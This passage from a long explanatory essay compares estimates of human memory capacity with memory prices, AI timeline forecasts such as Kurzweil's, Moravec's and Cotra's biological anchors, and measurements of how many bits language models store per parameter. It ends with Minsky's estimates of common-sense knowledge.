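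Flash storage, the kind in solid-state drives, reached that price around the beginning of 2013. Lucas123 reported in *SSD Prices Continue 3-Year Plunge* that the better deals at the end of 2012 were 80 to 90 cents a gigabyte. DSHR's Blog (2015) gives average prices of 99 cents for 2012, 68 cents for 2013 and 39 cents for 2015.

But Kurzweil's forecast was for RAM, the working memory that holds whatever a computer is currently using, and in 2018 RAM was still far too expensive to meet it. Battle Penguin's *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?* lists one buyer's prices per gigabyte over the years. In December 2018 the price was $10.31, so $1,000 bought 97 gigabytes, about a thirteenth of the target. By February 2025 the price had fallen to $1.41, and 1.25 terabytes would have cost about $1,760. In March 2026 the price was about $11.56, so the same amount would have cost about $14,450.

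Whether RAM ever met the target depends on which year's dollars and which memory prices are used. Kurzweil's disk chart was in constant 2000 dollars. If he meant his $1,000 that way, it is about $1,850 in early 2025 dollars, which would just have covered the purchase. The cheapest modules on sale may also have cost less than this buyer's. In *Historical memory prices 1960-2026*, a discussion vga1 started about the Stanford series, one reader put the series' highest price for 2026 at $5.375, roughly half of Battle Penguin's. Another reader warned that the newest points are for DDR3, an outdated type of memory. On a generous reading, the forecast came true about seven years late and stopped being true when prices rose again.

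| Type of memory | Price per gigabyte | When $1,000 bought 1.25 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard disk | $1 in 2004, $0.10 in 2010 | About 2005 |
| Flash | $0.80–0.90 at the end of 2012 | About 2013 |
| RAM | $10.31 in 2018, $1.41 in early 2025, $11.56 in 2026 | Early 2025 at best, and no longer in 2026 |

The choice of memory technology alone moves the date by twenty years. Kurzweil could reasonably use the date for flash. He observed that RAM would be millions of times faster than the brain's memory, and flash responds roughly a thousand times more slowly than RAM, so flash might still be fast enough. Using the flash date makes his forecast five years too late instead of seven years too early.

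RAM was late because its price began to fall more slowly. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* calculates from McCallum's data that the price of DRAM, the standard type of RAM, fell by about 36% a year between 1957 and 2018, halving every year and a half. From 2010 it fell by only 15% a year. The reader who looked up the 2026 price found a low of $3.70 in October 2012. If prices had kept falling at the long-run rate from then on, they would have reached 80 cents during 2016. Kurzweil's projection was therefore slightly cautious, given the trend he knew.

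*Computer memory DRAM prices surge faster than gold* (Ngo, 2026) attributes the reversal of 2025 and 2026 to a different cause, demand from AI data centres. It cites a report that contract prices in the third quarter of 2025 were 171.8% higher than a year before. By August 2026, memory prices had risen by more than 400% since the start of 2024, according to a J.P. Morgan estimate in TechSpot. The growth of AI has thus made Kurzweil's human-sized memory more expensive. Flash prices have also risen, but $1,000 would still buy 1.25 terabytes unless flash cost more than twice its 2015 price.

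### How far an error in the estimate moves the date

Kurzweil's figure of 10¹³ bits was one of many, and estimates of a person's memory run from about 10⁹ bits, for what people can show they remember, to 10¹⁸ and beyond for a copy of every connection in the brain. If prices fall at a steady rate, it is easy to work out what such disagreements do to the date:

change in date = time for the price to halve × log₂(ratio of the two estimates)

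A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings, which take about 20 years at 18 months each. The whole span from 10⁹ to 10¹⁸ bits is a factor of a billion, or 29.9 doublings, which take about 45 years at the same rate.

Those are surprisingly small shifts for such enormous errors, and they explain much of the appeal of this kind of forecast. A forecaster who is wrong by a factor of ten loses only five years. But the tolerance comes entirely from the speed of the trend. At the rate AI Impacts found for RAM since 2010, a tenfold fall in price takes about 14 years:

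| Error in the memory estimate | Price halves every 18 months | RAM prices since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | 5 years | 14 years |
| Factor of 10,000 | 20 years | 56 years |
| Factor of 1,000,000,000 | 45 years | 126 years |

Even the slower rate is uncertain. A second set of prices that AI Impacts examined fell by only 12% a year after 2010. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes 18.5 years, and the figure in the bottom row of the table rises to about 166 years. AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* found that disk prices had fallen tenfold every 4.6 years over the long run but had hardly dropped between 2011 and 2015.

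The calculation also shows that the memory estimate gave little support to Kurzweil's other dates. If his 2018 date was right for 10¹³ bits and prices halved every 18 months, Landauer's 10⁹ bits would have been affordable in 1998. Kurzweil's revised estimate from 2012, about 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits, gives 2009, and his 10¹⁸ bits for copying every connection gives 2043. The dates for memory and processing speed fell within the same few years only because he allowed a million bits per chunk. With a more typical 100 bits, they would have been more than twenty years apart.

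### Yudkowsky's objection

A more serious objection is that no human quantity can determine a date, even if the count of bits and the price trend are both exactly right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, argues this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imagined conversations with forecasters that begins in 1988. Most of the forecasters measure computing power, but the argument applies equally to memory.

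In Yudkowsky's reasoning, the date when someone builds a machine as capable as a person depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware it takes to build one with a given amount of knowledge. As knowledge grows, the hardware required falls. The date is when the growing amount of available hardware meets the shrinking amount required.

Forecasters can draw the rising line from price charts, but nobody knows how to draw the falling one. Measuring the brain doesn't help, because the brain's resources are what evolution ended up using, with methods very unlike an engineer's. Someone who knows how much memory a brain has still doesn't know how much a machine would need with the methods of 2018, or how quickly that amount is shrinking.

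Yudkowsky compares forecasting AI from computation to forecasting it from energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. They presumably use computation in completely different ways too, and a forecast based on computation only seems more reasonable because we know less about how they use it.

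Hans Moravec, a roboticist, studied the retina to estimate the computing power of the brain. In 1988 he put it at 10¹³ operations a second, and predicted that supercomputers would be that fast by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, close to when he predicted, but human-level AI did not arrive.

Moravec may have underestimated the brain, but Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec point out that even an error of three orders of magnitude would delay the predicted date by only ten years. More hardware also would not necessarily have helped, because researchers of the time didn't know how to use it. In 2007 the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged 107 models. Its makers did this because they had no standard way to get a far better result by putting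 far more computing power into one model.

Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a mind. The machine-learning methods that later made use of more hardware need most of their computation for training, the long process of adjusting a network's parameters on examples. Training can take millions or billions of times as much computation as a single use of the finished model, but a forecaster in 1988 had no particular reason to measure it. Kurzweil's memory figure has a similar gap, since it covers the space needed to store a person's knowledge but not the work of acquiring it.

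Yudkowsky is confident that a machine could in principle match a person with less computation than a brain uses. Nerve cells rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of things at once to work quickly, while a fast chip can do many of them one after another. If he is right, the human figure isn't necessary. Moravec's case suggests that it isn't sufficient either, at least for people who don't know how to use it. The human figure would then give neither the earliest date nor the latest.

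Taken strictly, the objection applies to forecasts in both directions, yet Yudkowsky also thought that the best-known forecast of this type put AI too late. When his imaginary opponents ask how an estimate can be both uninformative and predictably too high, he concedes "some justice" in the complaint and separates the two claims. The argument about methods shows that the estimate has little bearing on the date. His belief that AI would come sooner rested on other grounds.

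### Cotra's lifetime anchor

Ajeya Cotra made the forecast in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI research now called Coefficient Giving. She estimated when "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would become affordable. She asked how much computing it takes to train something like a brain, rather than how much a brain does each second. She considered several possible answers, which she called biological anchors.

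The simplest is the lifetime anchor. According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, it treats a person's growth from birth to adulthood as a training run and adds up all the computation the brain performs along the way. The sum is easy to reproduce:

1. A report on brain computation for Coefficient Giving finds it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second are enough to match what the brain does.
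2. Eighteen years contain about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds.
3. Multiplying the two gives between 5.7 × 10²¹ and 5.7 × 10²⁵ operations. With the middle value of 10¹⁵ a second, the answer is 5.7 × 10²³.

CeSIA estimates that training PaLM, a language model Google announced in 2022, took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is over four times the middle figure, yet PaLM clearly didn't match an educated adult. Either the true number is near the top of the range or, as Yudkowsky would expect, a lifetime's worth of computation isn't enough when machines are trained differently from how children learn.

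This anchor is one of six hypotheses in Cotra's report, according to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The largest estimate is for the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved, about 10⁴¹ operations, or more than 10¹⁷ times the lifetime figure. Cotra weighted the hypotheses and combined them with forecasts of falling hardware prices and rising spending. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

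Unlike Moravec and Kurzweil, Cotra also tried to estimate Yudkowsky's falling line, which tracks the computation needed for a given task. She assumed that better methods would halve it every two to three years. Yudkowsky thought this misdescribed how methods improve. Taken literally, her assumption implies that someone using 2006 techniques could have played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players a decade later. He didn't believe this, because the older techniques could not have used the extra power.

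### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, accepted much of this criticism in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed that nobody is likely to build transformative AI by the brute-force training whose cost Cotra estimated, and that her model leaves out important obstacles, such as finding suitable training data. He defended the model as a way of setting rough limits on AI timelines.

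The argument is that if an extremely wasteful method would work given enough money, somebody will probably have used it, or found a cheaper one, by the year it becomes affordable. That year is therefore a "soft" upper limit on the date. A forecaster doesn't need to know what new methods will be found, because they can only bring the date forward. Karnofsky used this reasoning, along with his general caution, to put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100, and at no less than 10% by 2036.

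This answers the charge that changing methods make the exercise worthless, but only if the wasteful method works at all, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that a model with the design of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, however large it grew. Karnofsky replied, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, that something "not too far off" that design was a strong contender, and that decades of further work would probably supply whatever was missing. By this point the disagreement was about engineering, so no measurement of the brain could have settled it.

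This defence doesn't work for Kurzweil's memory estimate. Cotra's method is wasteful, but it is a procedure, which consists of training a very large network for a very long time. Kurzweil's estimate gives an amount of memory to buy, 1.25 terabytes, without a procedure for using it. He did have one in mind, copying the methods of the brain, but how long that would take depends on neuroscience, not on the price of memory.

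Karnofsky also defended Moravec, arguing that someone in 1988 who wanted to know whether human-level AI was decades or centuries away would have learned more from Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 than from the common assumption that it was nowhere near. If AI does arrive in the 2030s, he thought, an error of ten or twenty years would be rather impressive for a forecast from 1988. The comparison with the alternatives is fair, but a forecast can be nearly right for reasons unrelated to its argument. Yudkowsky cited a rule of thumb from the writer Charles Platt, that people always predict strong AI about thirty years ahead. Someone who followed Platt's rule in 1988, without measuring anything, would have said 2018, which is within Moravec's range. Karnofsky doubted that past forecasts fit the rule so neatly.

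### How the forecasts fared

By 2026 Cotra's central date looked much too late. That year's Astral Codex Ten retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that most current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and attributes Cotra's error mainly to a single number.

In a 2025 "report card", John Crox compared data from Epoch AI with the assumptions made by Cotra and by Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023. Cotra and Davidson expected "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in method, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, but they expected better methods to add about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%.

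Cotra drew mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress towards transformative AI, because image recognition was a narrow problem with a clear benchmark that researchers could work on directly. She wrote at the time that she had spent less effort on this part of the model than on any other. Later research found instead that methods improve faster on hard tasks, where more remains to be discovered.

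The growth rate affected the forecast date much more than the choice of anchor did. According to the retrospective, the forecast required about twelve orders of magnitude of growth, which takes nearly 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Removing every anchor except the most plausible, a brain-sized model that can plan over hours or days, barely changes the result, because the very high and very low anchors cancel out.

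Kurzweil's memory forecast and Cotra's forecast both went wrong on a growth rate. Kurzweil overestimated how fast RAM would get cheaper, and Cotra underestimated how fast training would become more effective. These rates caused more error than the human yardsticks, though most of the argument was about the yardsticks and few people questioned the rates. The blogger Nostalgebraist was one who did, complaining that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two carelessly chosen parameters, such as progress in methods. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI evaluation company Apollo Research, objected that she had treated such rates as single fixed values. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

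Yudkowsky's record is mixed. According to the Astral Codex Ten retrospective, the change of method he expected hasn't happened. Larger models have kept improving fairly predictably, well past the point where he suspected they would stop. The main departure is that since about 2024 developers have also let models use more computation on each answer, which the retrospective treats as too small a change to count. But he was right that Cotra's date was too late. He had argued that either existing methods would succeed early or researchers would find better ones before 2050, and so far the first has happened.

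He had also warned that someone would choose a trend with hindsight and then find that everything had happened on trend. Crox's correction is better than that, because he took the new rates from measurements and did not adjust them to produce a particular year. Still, 2030 is itself a forecast, so it shows that the model's date matches current opinion once its inputs are right. Current opinion now rests largely on other evidence, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

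Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of 2029 also falls within the current range, but very little of its reasoning has proved correct. Companies achieved this progress by training networks in giant data centres, at costs many thousands of times his $1,000, without waiting for neuroscientists to explain the brain.

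## Measuring a machine in the same units

Kurzweil's 2005 passage ends with an amount of memory and a date, and doesn't measure any machine. The size of a neural network's file is only an upper limit on how much information the network has learned. A network with a billion parameters, each kept as a 16-bit number, fills 16 billion bits of storage. It fills the same amount before training, when its parameters are random and it has learned nothing.

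Researchers measure how much a network has memorized by training it on data they made up, so that they know exactly how many bits of information the data contain. They then test how much of that information the trained network reproduces. Landauer used a similar method with people. Most results for networks fall between one and four bits per parameter.

### Random sequences and the plateau

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on sequences of random tokens. (A token is the unit in which a language model reads text, usually a word or part of one.) Random sequences have no grammar or meaning, so a network can predict them only if it has memorised them. The measurement works like this:

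1. Each sequence has 64 tokens, and each token is a random choice from 2,048. One such choice takes 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704 bits.
2. The trained network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives the correct one a probability of one half, identifying that token takes only one more bit, so the network has supplied the other 10.
3. The bits supplied, added up over the whole dataset, are the amount memorised.
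4. The researchers repeat the training with larger and larger datasets. The most that a network memorises from any of them is its capacity.

Networks memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A network with 6.86 million parameters, for example, levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, which is enough to store some 35,700 random sequences.

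Networks that used 16-bit numbers memorised an average of 3.51 bits per parameter, and those that used 32-bit numbers memorised 3.83. Doubling the space for each parameter therefore raised the average by only 9%. Individual networks ranged from 2.9 to 4.2 bits per parameter. All these figures are lower bounds on what a network can memorise, because training doesn't always find the best settings.

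### Memorising and generalising

A network can also get an answer right without having stored it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that reproduces the number may have memorised it or learned to multiply. They count what a model learns about particular training examples as memorisation, and what it learns about the process that produced them as generalisation. They used random data because a model can't generalise from it.

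A network trained on ordinary text can both memorise passages and learn patterns that help it predict new text. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on web pages, the networks memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. When trained on more text than that, they memorised less of each passage and got better at predicting text they had never seen. One explanation is that a network without room for separate passages has to store what the passages have in common.

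A network can need fewer parameters to solve arithmetic problems than to memorise their answers. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small networks on division modulo a prime number, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. For the prime 113, the training set had 6,328 problems. Memorising the answers as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits, or 55,000 parameters at the capacity Song and Ye measured for their networks. Some slightly smaller networks got nearly all the problems right, including the half they had not seen in training, so they must have found something more compact than a list of answers.

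Bits per parameter measure how much a network can store, while Landauer estimated how much people had actually stored in memory. Comparing his figure with a network's capacity therefore favours the machine, because that capacity may hold very little useful information.

### Two bits of usable fact per parameter

An earlier study measured something closer to what people mean by knowledge. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and gender. They picked every detail at random from lists of known length, so each person's details, excluding the name, contained 47.6 bits of information. They wrote these details up as short biographies in varied wording and trained networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters on them.

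When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the networks' storage peaked at between 2 and 2.3 bits of fact per parameter. At two bits, a network with 100 million parameters could store the details of nearly four million people. With a little further training, the networks could answer questions such as when a given person was born, so they had done more than memorise sentences.

The figure of two bits held for several network designs, but it depended heavily on training:

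- If the network met each fact only 100 times, capacity fell to one bit per parameter.
- Rounding the finished network's parameters to 8 bits cost nothing, but rounding them to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7.
- If seven-eighths of the training text was junk and the network met each useful fact 100 times, it stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge. A label on the useful text, similar to a website's name at the top of a page, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

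Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that a network with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. The 14 billion figure follows from their measurements, but they didn't measure how much knowledge the texts contain. They believed that those 20.5 billion words hold fewer than 14 billion bits, or less than 0.7 bits per word.

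### Measurements from 2026

Later work has mostly confirmed the range, though *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) at first seems to contradict it. The paper looks for the smallest network that can perfectly memorise a set of random facts, each in the form "Paris, capital of, France". It finds that capacity grows exponentially with the network's width, the number of values used to represent each token. If that held for whole models, dividing a human estimate by a fixed number of bits per parameter would make no sense.

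The exponential growth appears in a parameter count that excludes the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every token in the network's vocabulary. The largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. The network that memorised it had only 4,617 parameters outside the table, an apparent 152 bits per parameter. Including the table's 316,000 parameters lowers this to 2.2, and the figure stayed between 2.04 and 2.19 for all six of the larger datasets.

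How this applies to commercial models is still somewhat uncertain. Basareh and colleagues gave every entity its own row in a table, which grew with the number of facts, whereas an ordinary language model has a fixed vocabulary. They didn't test whether the rest of the network could store facts as densely with a fixed table. They also showed that careless tuning makes capacity look smaller than it is, another reason to treat all these figures as lower bounds.

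Song and Ye applied a version of Morris and colleagues' method to their own networks and got only 0.785 bits per parameter. Their networks had to learn one random answer for each four-token problem, instead of a whole random sequence. Capacity per parameter evidently depends on what a network has to store and how it is trained.

| Measurement | What the network stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
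| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.5–3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Facts in invented biographies | 2.0–2.3 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | The same | about 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, rounded to 4 bits | The same | 0.7 |
| Basareh and colleagues, larger datasets | Random facts, recalled perfectly | 2.0–2.2 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers to short problems | 0.8 |

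### The human estimates as thresholds

Dividing an estimate of human memory in bits by the number of bits a network can store per parameter gives the number of parameters it would need to hold as much. The table uses 3.6 bits per parameter, a typical result for random data, and 2 bits, the figure for well-learned facts.

| Human estimate | Bits | Parameters at 3.6 bits each | Parameters at 2 bits each |
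|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of English (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 1.25 × 10⁷ | 3.5 million | 6.3 million |
| What a person remembers (Landauer) | 10⁹ | 280 million | 500 million |
| Ten bits a second for life | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 4.2 billion | 7.5 billion |
| Kurzweil, 2012 | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 44 billion | 80 billion |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹³ | 2.8 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Synapses at a byte each (AI Impacts) | 8 × 10¹³ to 8 × 10¹⁴ | 22–220 trillion | 40–400 trillion |
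| Every connection (Kurzweil, 2005) | 10¹⁸ | 280,000 trillion | 500,000 trillion |

OpenAI's GPT-2 passed Landauer's estimate in 2019. Its largest version had 1.56 billion parameters, enough to store 5.6 billion bits at the higher rate and 3.1 billion at the lower. It would have passed even at one bit per parameter. At the twentieth of a bit that Allen-Zhu and Li found for useful facts mixed with junk, it would have held only 78 million bits. That is a strict comparison, though, because Landauer counted everything people remembered, useful or not. Anyone who took his figure as the threshold for human-level ability would have had to expect it by about 2019.

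LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed Turing's test, can also hold five to nine times Kurzweil's 2012 figure.

Kurzweil's 2005 figure is close to the size of the largest models. *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and described it as the world's largest open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. Its 2.8 trillion parameters could hold 10¹³ bits at 3.6 bits each, almost exactly Kurzweil's total, but only a little over half of that total at 2 bits each.

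Even the higher rate, 3.6 bits per parameter, is doubtful for Kimi K3, which SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists as using a 4-bit number format. The model would have to fill 90% of the available space with learned information, and no experiment has come close to that. At the 0.7 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured after rounding parameters to 4 bits, it would hold about 2 × 10¹² bits, a fifth of Kurzweil's figure.

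But Kurzweil was estimating the memory a program would need, not the information in it, so the raw size of the model is arguably a fairer comparison. Ten trillion bits can hold 2.5 trillion 4-bit parameters or 625 billion 16-bit ones. Kimi K3 exceeds this threshold in either format. Even if we accept Kurzweil's estimate for humans, his threshold can therefore range from 625 billion to 5 trillion parameters, depending on whether we measure raw size or stored information.

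Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates them from how many obscure facts the models know, such as the year an institution was founded or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Across 93 open-weight models, scores on about 1,300 questions rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Applying this relationship to GPT-5.5's score gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

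That range spans Kurzweil's threshold but is entirely below the 22 trillion parameters needed to match the lowest synapse estimate. The method extrapolates beyond the largest model used to fit the line, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and it underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer. It puts Claude Opus 4.8 at about a quarter of the size of Claude Opus 4.5, a difference Li attributes to more refusals, not a smaller network.

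### How far the small experiments reach

Landauer's threshold needs little extrapolation because, at 280 to 500 million parameters, it lies within the range of networks that Allen-Zhu and Li trained. Kurzweil's 2005 threshold needs much more, since Kimi K3 is about 5,600 times the size of their largest network and 140,000 times the size of the largest whose capacity Morris and colleagues measured.

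Morris and colleagues tested their constant indirectly on larger models. As training data outgrow a model's capacity, it gets harder to tell from the model's predictions whether a particular passage was in the data. They used their capacity estimate to predict how well a simple test would do this, on a scale where guessing scores 50. For a version of GPT-2 with 1.56 billion parameters, they predicted scores of 55, 75 and 95 on three sizes of dataset, and got 55, 71 and 96. For a version with 124 million parameters, the predictions were the same, and the actual scores were 53, 66 and 98. The general pattern held, but this is only loose support for a precise constant because one prediction was off by nine points.

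The largest models also have a different design. Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts, called experts, of which only a few work on each token. It has 896 experts and uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, according to Moonshot AI's information page, *Kimi K3*. Counting all the parameters seems right for measuring memory. Allen-Zhu and Li found that an ordinary network stored only 1.3 times as much as one with 32 experts, even though the network with experts used less than 9% of its parameters at a time. In Li's data, too, total size predicts a model's knowledge of facts better than the number of parameters in use.

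Low-precision training adds a further uncertainty. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, used 4-bit numbers throughout training instead of rounding at the end. Their smallest network, with 2.5 million parameters, kept 89% of the capacity of a 16-bit network of the same size, but one with 50 million kept only about 32%. This decline does not justify predicting that a network with trillions of parameters would keep almost none. When they studied even coarser networks, whose parameters could take only three values, they found that most of the loss came from unstable training. The networks learned many facts and then lost them, and a different training schedule raised the capacity of the largest more than fourfold.

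Full-sized models provide the most reassuring evidence that the conversion rate is stable. Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found no clear improvement in knowledge of obscure facts at a given size. Another group estimates that, over a similar period, the size needed for a given score on general benchmarks halved about every three and a half months. Better methods seem to increase the skill a model has per parameter, but not the number of facts it knows. A threshold for factual memory may therefore stay the same for years, while the size needed for a particular skill keeps falling, as Yudkowsky argued hardware requirements do in general.

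### A chess network beside a chess master

Chess allows a narrower comparison, because the human estimate began with chess and a network now plays it at a high level without calculating ahead. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), first titled "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search", describes a network with 270 million parameters trained to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. It plays the move with the highest estimate.

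The training data came from 10 million games on the chess site Lichess. Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that does search ahead, evaluated every legal move in every position, producing 15.3 billion estimates. The network was trained to predict which of 128 equal bands each estimate fell into. In very fast "blitz" games against people, it reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level.

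The network can't have done this by memorising Stockfish's answers. Choosing one of 128 bands takes seven bits, so 15.3 billion answers would take 107 billion bits if they were random. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the network can store 970 million bits, less than 1% of that total. Nearly every game also soon reaches a position that was not in the training data.

Those 970 million bits can be compared with the master's stock of patterns. A chunk of four pieces takes about 38 bits, and Kurzweil allowed a million:

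| Store of chess knowledge | Bits |
|---|---|
| 100,000 chunks at 38 bits each | 3.8 million |
| Network with 9 million parameters | 32 million |
| Network with 270 million parameters | 970 million |
| 100,000 chunks at a million bits each | 100 billion |

The larger network has about 250 times the capacity needed to list the master's chunks and about a hundredth of the capacity implied by Kurzweil's allowance. Its capacity works out to 9,700 bits per chunk for 100,000 chunks, or 19,400 for the usual figure of 50,000.

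The comparison is strong evidence that playing chess doesn't require a million bits per chunk, since a machine plays very well with far less. It doesn't show that 38 bits are too few, because that figure covers only the positions of the pieces, while the network's capacity has to cover everything it uses to choose a move. No one knows how much of that capacity is necessary. The version with 9 million parameters, whose capacity is only about eight times the master's list, solved 89% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 95% for the large version.

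Against other programs on Lichess, the large network was rated only 2299. People may resign lost positions that programs play on, and the two groups seldom play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. The network also had some help from Stockfish, which chose the move when the network's five best moves all looked certain to win. This was because the network tended to switch between winning plans without finishing the game.

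*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a network from the Leela Chess Zero project that also plays without search. BT4 won all five games against a player who was rated above 2100 but was well short of grandmaster strength.

A machine that can search needs less storage. The networks in DeepMind's AlphaZero have only 27.6 million parameters, about a tenth the size of the 270-million-parameter network. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament between programs, AlphaZero was rated 2470 with search, ahead of the larger network at 2299, but below 2000 without it. This illustrates Reddy's principle that knowledge and search can partly replace each other, so no single number of bits corresponds to a given playing strength.

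### Context windows and short-term memory

Parameters are roughly a network's long-term memory. Its counterpart to short-term memory seems to be the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Kimi K3's is 1,048,576 tokens. That number is about 260,000 times the four chunks that people can hold in mind, or 150,000 times Miller's seven, but these ratios may not show how much larger the model's short-term memory is.

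The division doesn't work because a token is a fixed piece of text, while the size of a chunk depends on what a person has learned. Ruoss and colleagues' network reads one chess position as 77 tokens. A master who recognises the opening may hold most of it as a single template, but a beginner would need many more chunks than anyone can hold. Converting both sides into bits doesn't help, since Miller's main finding was that short-term memory has no fixed size in bits.

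The two also do different jobs. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, points out that language models of this type have no separate memory store for what they have just read, and can consult all of the preceding text at once. They are more like Chase and Simon's players copying a board they could see than the same players rebuilding one from memory. A better human counterpart to a million-token window might be a shelf of open books, though a model can consult the whole shelf far faster than a person can.

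A model can't always use the text in its context window. Janik gave GPT-J, an older model with about 6 billion parameters, lists of up to 20 facts such as "Paul has a guitar", followed by unrelated text and a question. It did best on facts near the beginning and end of the list, as people do. New facts about the same people hurt its recall much more than meaningless filler did. Janik argued that the model had learned these patterns from the way people write, because nothing in its design required them.

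Newer models hardly forget anything on tests of this length. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave the same ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks included repeating digits forwards and backwards, noticing when a letter matched one shown a few steps earlier, retelling a story, and finding routes on a map that was no longer in view. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model, even those with only 8 billion parameters, repeated 20 without error. The models' scores were close to perfect on all ten tasks, so the tests give only a lower limit on how much the models can hold in memory.

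Telling the models to behave like people with limited memories made little difference on most tasks. Wang and colleagues then imposed a limit directly by letting a model write notes under four headings while it read and making it answer from the notes alone. This brought its scores much closer to people's on tasks such as repeating digits. But on questions about a Wikipedia article, it made no difference to how closely Claude Opus 4.6 resembled people, perhaps because the notes had no length limit and each could be a whole summary.

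## Whether equal storage means equal ability

In 2019, GPT-2 had enough storage for everything Landauer estimated a person remembers, but it was clearly less able than an educated adult. Someone who believes in memory thresholds can answer that Landauer's estimate was too low, or that GPT-2 had stored the wrong things. The first answer is compatible with using human memory as a yardstick, but the second leaves it much less useful, because it implies that human-sized storage isn't sufficient for human ability. A forecaster could still hold that such storage is necessary.

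### A hundred thousand elements of knowledge

Marvin Minsky was among the boldest in claiming that a machine with enough knowledge would have humanlike intelligence. In his introduction to *Semantic Information Processing*, a 1968 collection of AI papers that he edited, he asked how much knowledge that would take. He left out specialist knowledge and counted what ordinary common sense requires, such as how objects behave in space, what a few thousand things are for, and facts about people and organisations.

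Minsky thought a person has more than 10,000 pieces of knowledge in fewer than ten areas. He also could not find a hundred things about which a person knows a thousand facts, or a thousand things about which a person knows a hundred. Each pair of numbers multiplies to 100,000, his estimate of how many pieces of knowledge a machine would need to "behave with reasonable sensibility in ordinary situations". He added that a million elements, "if properly organized", should be enough for a very great intelligence, and told unconvinced readers to multiply his figures by ten.

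Minsky's later count by realms came to a few dozen million items, about 360 times his earlier count. He had no new measurements, but he now allowed a million items in each area instead of 10,000, and a few dozen areas instead of ten. The argument can't fix a threshold, because the estimate can change this much on one careful person's judgement.

The emphasis on knowledge was more influential than the number. *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* describes a paradigm shift in which researchers stopped looking for a few powerful techniques and came to see representing large amounts of knowledge as the fundamental problem.

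### Dreyfus on choosing the relevant fact

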